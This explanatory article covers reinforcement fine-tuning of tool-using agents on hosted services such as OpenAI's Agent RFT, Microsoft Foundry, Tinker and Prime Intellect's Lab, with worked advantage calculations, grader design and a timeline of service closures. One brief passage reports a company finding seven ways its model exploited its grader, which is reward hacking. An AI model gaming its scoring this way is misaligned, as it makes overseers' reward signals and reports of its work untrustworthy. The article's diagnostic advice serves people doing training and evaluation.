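# Training tool-using agents on hosted reinforcement fine-tuning services

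## What does hosted training of a tool-using agent involve?

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a particular task. The model attempts the task many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains the model to reproduce answers that somebody wrote beforehand. Since 2025, several companies have offered reinforcement fine-tuning as a hosted service. They supply the processors and training software, and the customer supplies the task, the scoring and any tools the model needs.

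Many customers want to train an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools to act on the outside world while it works, for example by querying a database or issuing a refund. *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk by Zi and Hang, two OpenAI staff, about their company's service, describes a fairly small agent. It receives a question about a company's finances, such as what Intel's five-year cumulative return was in 2013, and has to find the answer in about 2,800 documents. It can search the collection, list files or open a document, and it may make at most ten tool calls. Each call and its result go into the agent's context window, the running text that the model reads before it writes each new token (a word or piece of a word).

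A capable model can often do something like this without extra training. Hang argues for training because a company's own tools may differ from those the developer used to train the model, so the model may call one tool far too often, or call five when one would do. He still advises customers to improve their prompts first, because setting up the tools and scoring for a training run takes considerable work.

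### The parts of the system

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer or a cut-off. It consists of *turns*, each a stretch of model output followed by whatever comes back. The *environment* is the code and state that the agent acts on: the task, the tools, what the tools return, and the scoring. The *harness* is the program around the model that builds its prompts, passes on its tool calls and manages its context window. The *grader* turns a finished rollout into a number, the reward. A grader can be a few lines of code, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a web service that the customer runs. Companies divide these parts differently. For example, Prime Intellect hosts training for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and its documentation, *The Environment Model*, counts the harness as part of the environment.

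The service runs two separate programs, a *sampler* that generates the rollouts and a *trainer* that updates the weights. The trainer has to send its new weights to the sampler before the next rollouts can use them.

Many hosted services use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, U (d by r) and V (r by k). The model then computes with W + UV, and training changes only U and V. The rank r is small. Thinking Machines Lab's *The Cookbook's RL Abstractions*, a tutorial for its training service Tinker, uses a rank of 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 1.6 percent as many.

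LoRA lets a hosting company keep one large model unchanged and give each customer a small add-on, so many customers can share the hardware that holds the model. Thinking Machines Lab gives this as its reason for using LoRA. The method may reduce quality. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reports that models trained with LoRA often do worse than fully fine-tuned ones, but that Thinking Machines Lab says its own implementation can match full fine-tuning.

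### One training step

A *training step* is one update of the weights from one batch of rollouts. Suppose the batch contains only the question about Intel.

The sampler first generates a *group* of several rollouts of the same task, four in this example. The model picks each token partly at random, so the rollouts soon diverge. Whenever the model writes a tool call, generation pauses, the tool runs, its result is added to the context window, and generation resumes. Suppose the first rollout finds the right page quickly and correctly answers 114 percent. The second opens the report for the wrong year and answers from that. The third uses all ten tool calls without reaching an answer. The fourth opens two irrelevant files before it finds the right page and answers correctly.

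The grader then scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The answers in the financial task are numbers, but Zi's team used a language model as the grader because a plain numerical comparison would have marked some correct answers wrong for their formatting or units.

Next the service, or the customer's code, converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the average of its group. The trainer uses the advantages to update the weights, then passes the new weights to the sampler. vLLM (2026), an open-source engine that several training systems use as their sampler, now has standard functions for this transfer, which the training program calls after every step or every few steps. If the sampler keeps working between transfers, it produces *stale rollouts*, which come from an older version of the weights than the one the trainer is updating.

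Real training steps are much bigger. The sample configuration in Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) sets a batch size of 512 with 16 rollouts per task, for 100 steps. That is 32 tasks per step and 51,200 rollouts in total, and for an agent each rollout may involve several live tool calls.

### From rewards to weights

For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean:

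Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, as does the formula in the RLHF Book lecture *RL Implementation & Practice*. Here the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages would become +1, −1, −1 and +1. The division matters more for lopsided groups. If only one rollout of four succeeds, the plain advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 scales them to 1.73 and −0.58, so a rare success on a hard task has a larger effect on the weights.

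Thinking Machines Lab's tutorial subtracts only the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward to get its advantage. In its example, four attempts at a multiplication problem receive rewards of −0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which give advantages of −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. A reward of 0.9 gives a small advantage when most of the group got the same reward.

The trainer then adjusts the weights, written θ, to increase this quantity:

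J(θ) = (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ(θ) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens it wrote in rollout i. For the Intel question, J = ¼ (0.5 L₁ − 0.5 L₂ − 0.5 L₃ + 0.5 L₄). Raising J makes the tokens of the first and fourth rollouts more probable and those of the second and third less probable. This is the simplest form of policy gradient, where the "policy" is the rule by which a model chooses its output. The variant that compares rollouts within a group is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

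Working systems refine the objective by weighting each update by the ratio of the trainer's probability for a token to the probability the sampler recorded when it generated that token. This corrects for small numerical differences between the two programs and for stale rollouts. The code outline in *RL Training*, by Together AI, another company that hosts open-weight models, also sets a clipping limit of 0.2, which removes the incentive to move the ratio more than 20 percent away from 1 in a single update. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its service, describes sampling several responses per prompt and applying "policy-gradient updates", which is consistent with this method but doesn't confirm the exact formula.

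When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whether the rewards were all 0 or all 1. Thinking Machines Lab's tutorial filters out such groups. Its demonstration run has four steps, each with two problems and four rollouts per problem, and in two of those steps only four rollouts were left to train on. In one of those two steps, the remaining rollouts had a mean reward of 1.00, the maximum, so they too must have had identical scores, and the step provided no training signal. For the same reason, OpenAI warns in its guide that a model with a 0 percent success rate on a task cannot improve through this method.

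The other consequence is that every token the model wrote in the fourth rollout gets the same +0.5, including the calls that opened two irrelevant files. A single update therefore slightly encourages that detour. Training on many groups should correct this. Useless calls should appear in failures at least as often as in successes, so their effects cancel or turn negative, while calls that lead to right answers keep gaining. Hang calls this process of separating useful calls from useless ones "credit assignment" and regards it as the key to better agents. It gets harder as rollouts get longer, because one number has to cover more decisions.

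### Why the tool outputs do not count

Lᵢ(θ) covers only the tokens the model wrote. A rollout also contains the prompt and everything the tools returned, which can be most of the text for an agent that opens documents. Training code therefore uses a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each token the model wrote and a 0 for every other token. It multiplies the log-probabilities by the mask before summing them.

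Only the model's own tokens contribute to the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and the probabilities of the environment's responses, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the model's weights, θ, because changing the weights does not change what a search engine returns for a given query. Those terms therefore become zero when the trainer differentiates with respect to θ.

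If the model wrote 400 tokens in the first rollout and read 9,000 tokens of Intel's annual report, an update without a mask would mostly teach it to recite the report. The update might also encourage the model to write plausible tool results itself when it should be calling the tool. The masked tokens still go into the model as input, because it needs the report to choose its next action. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, likewise says of prompts that the model should condition on the question without learning to produce it.

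### One graded answer or many turns

OpenAI's guide illustrates single-turn training with a security questionnaire for a fictional company. One prompt asks whether the company has a dedicated security team. The model returns a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. Half the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the reference exactly, and half on a second model's rating of the explanation. The customer can write all the inputs in advance, upload them as a file and leave the rest to the service.

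What an agent reads on each turn depends on what it did on earlier turns, so someone has to run the tools live for every rollout. When OpenAI opened its service, a developer asked under *Fine-tuning updates*, the announcement on its forum, whether the service could train on multi-turn attempts with tool calls and a reward for the final result, and was told "not yet".

An agent's actions can affect what it sees next in two ways. With a search tool over a fixed collection, the agent's query determines what it reads next, but searching doesn't change the collection, so the same query always gets the same answer. With a terminal, the agent may edit a file on one turn and run the tests on the next, and the test results depend on the edit. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers an open-source training library, reserves the word "environments" for cases that keep state between turns. Ai2,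 a non-profit research institute, makes a similar distinction in its training code and gives a sandbox as its example of the stateful kind. A *sandbox* is an isolated machine or container in which one rollout's tool calls run, so that rollouts of the same task do not overwrite each other's files.

Longer tasks also make it harder to get a useful group. If a model gets each turn right 80 percent of the time, turns are independent, and a task needs ten correct turns in a row, the model completes the task about 11 percent of the time, and 63 percent of groups of four attempts contain no success. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so they often do better than this, but success still becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

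### Who runs which part

Hosted services differ mainly in how they divide the training loop between themselves and the customer. In *Agent RFT*, OpenAI's version for tool-using agents, the service runs the loop and calls the customer's tools. According to AI Engineer, which organised a conference where OpenAI presented Agent RFT, the service calls these tools through publicly hosted tool endpoints and can call the customer's scoring endpoint after each rollout. A *tool endpoint* is a web address, run by the customer, that carries out a tool call and returns its result.

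With Tinker, by contrast, the customer's own script runs the agent and calls the service for sampling and weight updates. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar product, in which one step consists of five calls: sample, compute the reward, work out the update, apply it, and sync the weights. The customer's own code computes the reward. With Prime Intellect's Lab, the customer instead packages the tasks, tools and scoring as a software module, and the service runs that module together with the training loop.

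| Arrangement | Who runs the loop | Where the tools run | What scores a rollout | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service calls the customer's endpoints | Service | Customer's servers | A grader set up at the service, or the customer's endpoint | Agent RFT, also through Microsoft Foundry |
| Customer calls training functions | Customer's script | Wherever the customer's script sends the calls | Customer's code | Tinker, Together Post-Training |
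| Service runs a packaged environment | Service | Wherever the package directs them, including sandboxes | Scoring functions in the package | Prime Intellect's Lab |

### Chronology

- May 2025: OpenAI opens reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, as OpenAI's *Dev Digest* for that month records. It covers single-turn tasks only.
- 1 October 2025: Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, launches Tinker for open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). General availability follows on 12 December.
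- 6 October 2025: OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announces custom tool calls and custom graders for its reinforcement fine-tuning beta, the beginnings of Agent RFT. In December, AliciaFrame (2025), in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, a Microsoft blog post, describes a private preview on Microsoft Foundry for o4-mini and GPT-5.
- 10 February 2026: Prime Intellect opens Lab to everyone, after a private beta in which customers completed more than 3,000 training runs.
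- 7 May 2026: OpenAI stops organisations that have never fine-tuned a model from starting. Active existing customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when their base model shuts down, which for GPT-5 happens on 11 December 2026.
- November 2026: Together Post-Training is on offer for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, after a closed beta that Together AI announced before August.

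## How does a service train a model against the customer's own tool endpoints?

With Agent RFT, the customer writes no training code but must run web servers that answer the model's tool calls throughout the training job. In *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, another talk by OpenAI's fine-tuning team, Hang and Zhou (2025) say that OpenAI had never before let its models interact with the outside world during training.

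Microsoft sells reinforcement fine-tuning of the same models on Foundry, its cloud platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's documentation includes some details that are missing from the OpenAI talks.

### What the customer submits

A customer can start a job from OpenAI's dashboard or from its own software. The customer chooses reinforcement as the training method, picks a base model, uploads training and validation tasks, lists the tools and defines a grader.

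The tasks go in a file, one per line. In Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, each line holds the conversation's opening messages, ending with one from the user, plus any extra fields the grader needs. For the question about Intel's five-year return, the user message would be the question and an extra field would hold the reference answer, 114 percent. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and screens both sets automatically before training starts.

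Each entry in the tool list gives an endpoint's web address and the headers (short labelled lines) to send with every request. A customer would normally use one header to carry a secret key. The endpoints need protection like this because, as Hang and Zhou explain, they have to be on the public internet.

The service can train a model to use a tool without information about how the tool works. Zi points out that a team can put software of any complexity behind an endpoint, as long as the endpoint accepts a call and returns a result. The tool can therefore be a keyword search or a virtual machine with a whole codebase on it.

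### One rollout, message by message

Take the Intel question again. Its three tools are called search, list and cat, the last of which opens a document. A rollout goes like this:

1. The service gives the rollout a unique identifier and passes the question and the tool descriptions to the model.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a function call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it might be a search for Intel's cumulative return.
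3. The service pauses generation and posts the call to the customer's search endpoint, with the identifier attached.
4. The customer's server runs the search and sends back the matching passages.
5. The service adds the passages to the context window and the model continues. It may search again, or use cat to open Intel's 2013 report, where page 13 has the figures.
6. The model writes its final answer. The service passes it to the grader, and the grader returns a number.

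The identifier matters because the service runs many rollouts at once. With a group of four, the customer's server receives four interleaved streams of requests about the same question, and without the identifier there is no reliable way to match each request to its rollout. This hardly matters for a search over a fixed collection, but a coding agent's calls have to reach the right sandbox, and the server can use the identifier to route them. The server can also record what each rollout did and use that record in scoring.

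Tool calls made during training reach real systems, so a model exploring different ways to use a refund tool will issue a lot of refunds. When an audience member asked about tools that are unsafe to use in training, Hang said that some customers build mock versions. He thinks mocks work well enough for teaching a model to send well-formed inputs, but poorly for teaching it to reason about the outputs, because a mock knowledge base would have to return convincing documents.

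### How the score comes back

An OpenAI grader can be a string comparison, a language model with a grading prompt, Python code, or an endpoint. A *multigrader* combines the scores of several graders with a formula. Foundry has the same kinds of grader, and Microsoft (2026) added GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it to the available grading models in its April update.

Agents that change things in the customer's systems usually need the endpoint grader. On Foundry, Microsoft runs Python graders with no network access, 2 GB of memory, one processor core and a two-minute limit. These graders can compare an answer with a reference, but they can't look anything up in the customer's systems. If an agent says in its final message that it has refunded an order, a grader can verify this only by checking the billing records for that rollout. An endpoint grader receives the model's output, the row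 of task data and the rollout's identifier, so it can find those records and score what the agent did.

A multigrader can also reward efficiency. Suppose one grader gives 1 for a correct answer, another counts the tool calls, and the formula subtracts 0.02 per call. Four correct rollouts that used 4, 5, 7 and 10 calls would score 0.92, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80. Without the subtraction, they would all score 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group. With it, their advantages are 0.05, 0.03, −0.01 and −0.07, which push the model slightly towards fewer calls. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its service also divides by the standard deviation. If it does, the advantages become roughly 1.1, 0.7, −0.2 and −1.5. Training then favours fewer calls as strongly as it favours right answers over wrong ones in a mixed group, however small the penalty per call.

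OpenAI limits tool use more bluntly. The customer sets a maximum number of calls, and the service cuts off and penalizes any rollout that exceeds it. In the example Hang and Zhou show, the limit is ten calls. A rollout gets a reward of −1 for an eleventh call and 0.7 for reaching a final answer.

The size of the penalty for running out of calls changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. In the worked example earlier, two of the four rollouts of the Intel question were correct, one was wrong and one ran out of calls. With a score of 0 for running out, the advantages were 0.5 for each correct rollout and −0.5 for each of the others. With a score of −1, they become 0.75 for each correct rollout, −0.25 for the wrong answer and −1.25 for the rollout that ran out of calls. The model gets a much stronger signal to stop in time and a weaker one against answering wrongly.

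On a hard question, this can reinforce wrong answers. If three rollouts run out of calls and the fourth gives a wrong answer, the group's mean is −0.75 and the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.75. The model learns to give any answer before it reaches the limit. That may be acceptable early in training, when the model still needs to learn to finish, but it is a reason to follow OpenAI's general advice to choose tasks where guessing rarely works.

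### Limits on the endpoints

A mirrored copy of the documentation for Microsoft's private preview gives working limits for the endpoints. Microsoft may have changed them since.

An endpoint should be able to handle about 50 requests a second, and this rate also affects how quickly a training step can finish. The service accepts payloads of up to 1 MB. At about four characters per token, 1 MB of text is about 250,000 tokens, enough to fill or overflow many models' context windows, so a customer with a tool like `cat` will probably want to return less than the limit allows.

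The service waits up to 10 minutes for a response. It retries a failed call three times and then discards the rollout, which can distort training if failures are frequent. Errors in the 4xx range are the standard web codes for a faulty request, such as a missing argument or a file that doesn't exist, and the service instead passes these to the model as the result of its call. The model can then correct its request, and training can make the mistake less common. The customer's server therefore has to return the right codes. If it crashes and reports a 4xx error, the model receives an error it didn't cause and may learn to avoid a working tool.

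The model can make several tool calls in parallel within one turn. The customer can set a maximum number of steps per rollout, which is 10 in the sample job.

### The FinQA run

OpenAI's worked example uses FinQA, a 2021 benchmark that tests numerical reasoning over company reports. In the original version, the model receives the relevant report along with the question. Zi and her colleagues made the task harder, and closer to what businesses build, by making the model find the report among 2,800 documents in at most ten calls. The search tool can match keywords or use *embeddings*, numerical representations of text that let it find passages with a similar meaning.

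Over about 50 training steps, the average reward on the validation questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65, which Zi describes as a relative improvement of roughly 23 percent. Over the same period, the model used fewer reasoning tokens and made fewer tool calls.

It isn't clear how much of the 0.12 gain came from better financial reasoning. The grader was a language model, and Zi doesn't say whether it gave partial credit, so a reward of 0.65 need not mean that 65 percent of answers were right. Some of the gain could have come from learning to finish within ten calls. A model that needs twelve calls to find the right page fails under this limit, and learning to find it sooner would raise its score even if it read balance sheets no better than before. That would still be useful to a customer that pays for every call and has users waiting.

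Chance is a smaller worry. If the grader gives only 0 or 1, the standard error of an average near 0.6 is about 0.05 with 100 validation questions and 0.015 with 1,000. Zi doesn't say how many there were. Luck would be unlikely to explain a rise of 0.12 with several hundred questions, but it would be harder to rule out with 100. Zi also calls step 50 the optimal point, which suggests that the team picked its best checkpoint from these same curves. Choosing it that way tends to inflate the result slightly, and a separate set of test questions would have avoided this bias.

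The run is an easy test of the protocol because the three tools only read data, the collection never changes, and ten calls is a short rollout. Other customers connected much more demanding environments. Cosine, which makes coding agents, trained with about 30 tools, including terminal and browser sessions.

### What the customer cannot see or set

The customer controls the tasks, the tools and the scoring, but has only a few controls over the training itself. Microsoft lists four settings specific to reinforcement fine-tuning: how often to run evaluations, how many samples to use in each, how much reasoning effort the model should make, and how much to multiply the computing power used for exploration. The settings for supervised fine-tuning also apply. If the customer leaves a setting on automatic, the service chooses a value based on the training data.

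None of these settings lets the customer choose the training algorithm. The customer can't supply its own formula for advantages, change the clipping limit or decide how stale a rollout may be, so a researcher can't use the service to test a new training method. The exploration multiplier presumably changes how many rollouts the service generates, but Microsoft doesn't define it in those terms.

Customers also have little access to the model's reasoning. Microsoft's training metrics include the average number of reasoning tokens at each step, which shows how much the model reasons but not the content of that reasoning. The documented inputs to a grader are the model's output text or structured output, so a customer can reward an answer and, through its own logs, a pattern of tool calls. The customer has no documented way to reward sound reasoning or to look up why the model made a strange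 call.

Average rewards can also mislead. In a batch with a mean reward of 0.5, every group might contain two successes and two failures, in which case the model learns from all of them, or half the groups might have succeeded completely and the other half failed completely, in which case it learns nothing. A customer with an endpoint grader can tell these cases apart by logging the scores and sorting them by task, because each score passes through the customer's own server along with the task data. This is a good reason to run an endpoint grader even when a simpler one would do.

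Customers can at least read what reaches their servers. Mako, a company that trains models to write code for graphics processors, reviewed its rollouts by hand and found seven ways the model was exploiting its grader. Microsoft suggests a cruder warning sign, which is that the model may be exploiting the grader if training and validation rewards diverge significantly.

The customer doesn't receive the weights either. It uses the trained model through OpenAI's or Microsoft's ordinary interface, and only as long as the company keeps that model running. The customer also pays for a job that goes wrong, although Microsoft pauses each job when training and grading costs reach $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job, but a resumed job has no further spending cap.

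### Why OpenAI is closing the platform

OpenAI is closing fine-tuning in stages. According to its *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off access for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

According to OpenAI's email to developers, quoted by the software company Tessl, the reason is that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". This is a good argument against much supervised fine-tuning, which companies often used to get a particular tone or output format, but less clearly one against Agent RFT. Hang's case for training agents was that a customer's tools differ from the ones OpenAI trains with, and a model that follows instructions very well can still use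 an unfamiliar tool badly.

Stronger base models weaken the case for agent training in another way, because a fine-tuned model stays tied to its old base while OpenAI releases new ones. By August 2026, the company was recommending GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model that isn't fine-tuned, as the replacement for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini. A customer's training has to add more than the progress between the two models, and OpenAI has published no comparison showing how often it does. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one developer guessed that the company's aim was to save money, but OpenAI hasn't given that as a reason.

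The closure also invalidates OpenAI's earlier answer about what to do when a better base model comes out. Hang told an audience member that the customer keeps the same tools and graders, selects the new model from a menu and trains again. This was sound engineering advice, but it depended on OpenAI adding new models to the menu.

### Which agent training jobs can still run

As of 5 December 2026, Microsoft Foundry is the only service where a customer can still train an OpenAI model as an agent and expect to use it for more than a few days. Microsoft limits this training to existing customers and those it approves.

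Less is left on OpenAI's own platform than its official end date of 6 January suggests. Its public guide lists o4-mini as the only model that supports reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found both still on the shutdown list two weeks before that date. It also points out confusing wording: OpenAI promises that fine-tuned models will work until it "deprecates" the base model, but defines deprecation as the announcement of a shutdown, which for o4-mini came in April. Fine-tuned models kept working after the announcement, so in practice the shutdown date is the one that matters.

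Some customers could also train GPT-5, with access arranged through an OpenAI account director. The GPT-5 snapshot is due to shut down on 11 December, so a model from a job that finished today would be usable for only six days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but doesn't specify whether this covers fine-tuned models. The platform's last month is therefore mostly useful for older models that don't support reinforcement fine-tuning. Even these won't be available for long, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leave OpenAI's interface eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

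Under its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft lets existing customers train o4-mini until at least 16 April 2027 and use the resulting models until 16 October 2027, almost a year after OpenAI's own cut-off. New customers could no longer train it once the base model retired from Foundry on 16 October 2026. Microsoft (2026) moved GPT-5 fine-tuning from preview to general availability in May 2026 for customers that it approves. The GPT-5 base model retires from Foundry on 6 February 2027, and Microsoft generally allows training at least until a base model retires.

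| Platform and model | Who can start a job now | How long the trained model works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o4-mini | Nobody, if the October shutdown went ahead | Until 23 October 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Existing customers with special access | Until 11 December 2026 |
| Foundry, o4-mini | Existing customers | Until 16 October 2027 |
| Foundry, GPT-5 | Customers with Microsoft's approval | No separate date in Microsoft's schedule |

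These dates apply to reinforcement fine-tuning in general, and a customer that wants to train with live tools may need additional permission. Microsoft's December 2025 announcement offered tool calls during training only as a private preview. The Foundry guide that lists GPT-5 as generally available still lists endpoint graders as a private preview with an unpublished interface, and it doesn't mention tool endpoints. The approval for GPT-5 probably covers single-turn jobs, and agent training probably still requires a place in the preview.

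Before starting a job, customers should also check that their grader still works. The models that Microsoft lists for grading, GPT-4o, o3-mini and the GPT-4.1 family, were all due to retire from Foundry between August and mid-October 2026. Microsoft may have kept them running for grading, since a grader doesn't need its own deployment. An endpoint grader avoids the problem because the customer chooses which model, if any, it uses.

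## How does Tinker let customers run the agent loop themselves?

With Tinker, unlike in Agent RFT, the customer's own program runs the training loop and calls the service only to generate text or update the weights. The customer can therefore choose the algorithm and read every token the model writes, but has to write or adapt much of the software that OpenAI runs for its customers.

### Four functions

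Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the product page, describes four main functions:

- `sample` generates tokens from a prompt.
- `forward_backward` runs training data through the model and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. It adds the result to any gradient already waiting and leaves the weights alone.
- `optim_step` uses the accumulated gradient to update the LoRA weights.
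- `save_state` stores the weights and the optimizer's internal records, so that training can resume later.

Tinker has separate calls for computing the gradient and updating the weights, so a customer can send a large batch in several pieces and then make a single update.

The sampler uses a snapshot of the weights that later training doesn't change. The customer's script has to request a new snapshot, usually after every training step. If it doesn't, the model being trained keeps improving, but every new rollout comes from the old snapshot.

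Tools don't need a public address, because the customer's program carries out the tool calls. A search index can stay on a company's internal network or on the laptop that runs the script. The text that the tools return still goes to Thinking Machines Lab, since the model has to read it. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that customers own their content, that the company never trains on it, and that it offers private network connections. A customer with confidential documents has to decide whether those terms are good enough.

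If one of Tinker's training processors fails during a request, the service restores the training state on a healthy machine and retries the request while the customer's code waits. The service doesn't protect against failures on the customer's side, so if their laptop crashes, training stops until someone restarts the script from the last saved state.

### From one task to a batch of training data

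A customer could write the whole training loop with these functions, but most would probably start from Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*, an open-source library with a standard loop and worked examples, including one that trains a model to use a search tool. The loop relies on a few classes, which are templates for parts of the customer's program.

`Env` represents the environment for one rollout, and the customer must write two methods for it. `initial_observation` returns the first prompt and a stop condition, which determines where the sampler ends the model's output. `step` receives the model's tokens and runs any tool call they contain. It then returns a reward, the next prompt with its stop condition, and a flag for whether the rollout has finished. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker_cookbook.rl.Env*, an environment with a token budget can end a rollout before any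 sampling if the first prompt is too long.

The program discards each `Env` instance after one rollout, so message history and counters don't carry over to the next. This doesn't isolate anything outside the instance, so two rollouts that edit the same database will still interfere with each other.

`EnvGroupBuilder` has a `make_envs` method that returns a fresh `Env` for each rollout in a group, and a `cleanup` method that releases resources such as sandboxes when the group finishes. Before cleanup, the optional `compute_group_rewards` method can add rewards that depend on the whole group. A customer could use it to have a second model compare the answers in pairs, which is often easier than scoring each one separately.

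`RLDataset` supplies the tasks. For each training step, its `get_batch` method returns a list of group builders, one per task. With 32 tasks and 16 rollouts per task, as in Prime Intellect's sample configuration, the 32 builders would create 512 environments in total.

For tasks with a single answer, the cookbook has a simpler class, `ProblemEnv`, with a built-in reward. A correct answer earns 1, and a badly formatted response loses 0.1 in the tutorials. This explains the rewards of −0.1 and 0.9 in the earlier multiplication example, where all four attempts failed the format check. In Thinking Machines Lab's output, each attempt reached the 512-token limit, so the sampler probably cut them off before they finished. The penalty had no effect on training because all four attempts received it, and subtracting the group's mean cancelled it out.

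### Renderers

Chat software represents a conversation as a list of messages, but a model reads and writes tokens. A *renderer* converts the messages into tokens in the format a particular model uses, and converts the model's output back into a message from which the program can extract a tool call.

This conversion can damage training if the program turns the model's tokens into text and later encodes that text again. A model might write "catalog" as two tokens, "cat" and "alog", while the encoder turns the same word into one. The text looks identical, but the trainer would calculate the probability of a token the model never chose. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* warns that in such cases the code keeps running but the gradient becomes unreliable.

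Hugging Face describes two solutions. Developers can write a renderer for each model family, which works but has to be updated whenever a format changes. Or they can keep the model's original tokens instead of re-encoding them, which requires a chat format that leaves earlier tokens unchanged when a tool result arrives. Tinker's cookbook takes the first approach. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) credits the cookbook with popularizing the idea, and the company has since released its own standalone library of renderers.

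### A two-turn search agent

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 06* tells customers to write `Env` directly for tasks that involve tools. The following pseudocode does this for the Intel question, with one search allowed:

```
class SearchEnv(Env):

    initial_observation():
        history = [question, instructions for calling search]
        return renderer.build_prompt(history), stop_condition

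    step(tokens):
        message = renderer.parse(tokens)
        add message to history

        if message contains a search call and no search has run yet:
            results = company_index.search(message.query)
            add results to history
            return reward 0, not finished,
                   renderer.build_prompt(history), stop_condition

        return reward 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0; finished
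```

On the first turn, the model might write a search for Intel's cumulative return. The program passes these tokens to `step`, which runs the search on the customer's machine and returns a longer prompt. On the second turn, the model writes "114 percent" and `step` returns a reward of 1. If the model instead tries to search again, the rollout ends with a reward of 0.

The standard training loop around this environment is also short:

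```
for each training step:
    sampler = snapshot of the current weights
    for each group builder in dataset.get_batch(step):
        run the group's rollouts with sampler
    remove groups whose rewards are all equal
    advantages = compute_advantages(groups)
    data = assemble_training_data(groups, advantages)
    forward_backward(data, "importance_sampling")
    optim_step(learning_rate)
```

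The customer can change any line of this code. Nous Research, a company that develops open-weight models, connected Tinker to Atropos, its own system for running environments, so that it could generate new rollouts while the trainer was working. Training steps took less time on average than with the default loop, and the average reward was about the same over 50 steps. However, overlapping rollouts with training can produce stale rollouts.

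### What the trainer receives

`assemble_training_data` turns the rollouts into `Datum` objects. Each `Datum` holds one sequence of tokens and the data needed for training on it. For reinforcement learning, this data is three lists with one entry per position: the token the model should predict there, the log-probability the sampler recorded for it, and its advantage. The prompt and the tool results get an advantage of zero, which has the same effect as the mask described earlier.

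The cookbook gives every token that the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage, but a customer can assign different values. A customer who could identify useless calls, such as those that opened irrelevant files in the fourth Intel rollout, could set their advantages to zero or below and leave the rest at +0.5. Agent RFT has no documented equivalent. The customer would still have to identify the useless calls reliably, because mislabeling useful calls would train the model to avoid them.

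Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* lists the formulas a customer can choose for the update. Several use the ratio of the trainer's probability for a token to the sampler's.

| Name in Tinker | What it does |
|---|---|
| `cross_entropy` | Makes a given text more likely, as in supervised fine-tuning |
| `importance_sampling` | Weights each token's update by the ratio |
| `ppo` | Clips the ratio to prevent large updates |
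| `cispo` | Clips the ratio and uses it to scale the gradient |
| `dro` | Adds a quadratic penalty as trainer and sampler diverge |
| `gspo` | Clips one ratio for the whole sequence |
| `stable_reinforce` | Aims to keep training stable when trainer and sampler differ; still in alpha |
| `forward_backward_custom` | Applies a formula that the customer writes, using the log-probabilities |

Once a token's probability has moved past the limit in the rewarded direction, the token stops contributing to the update under `ppo` but still contributes, with a capped weight, under `cispo`.

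Tinker sums the token losses in a sequence without dividing by the sequence's length. If two successful rollouts have the same advantage and one contains ten times as many model-written tokens, the longer one will usually influence the weights more. A customer who doesn't want this can divide each rollout's advantages by the number of tokens the model wrote.

### When a rollout trains as one sequence

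An agent's prompt usually grows with every turn. If each new prompt begins with the previous prompt and the model's reply, both unchanged, the conversation has what Thinking Machines Lab's *Sequence Extension* calls the extension property. The last prompt and reply then contain all the earlier ones, so the cookbook can train on the rollout as a single sequence.

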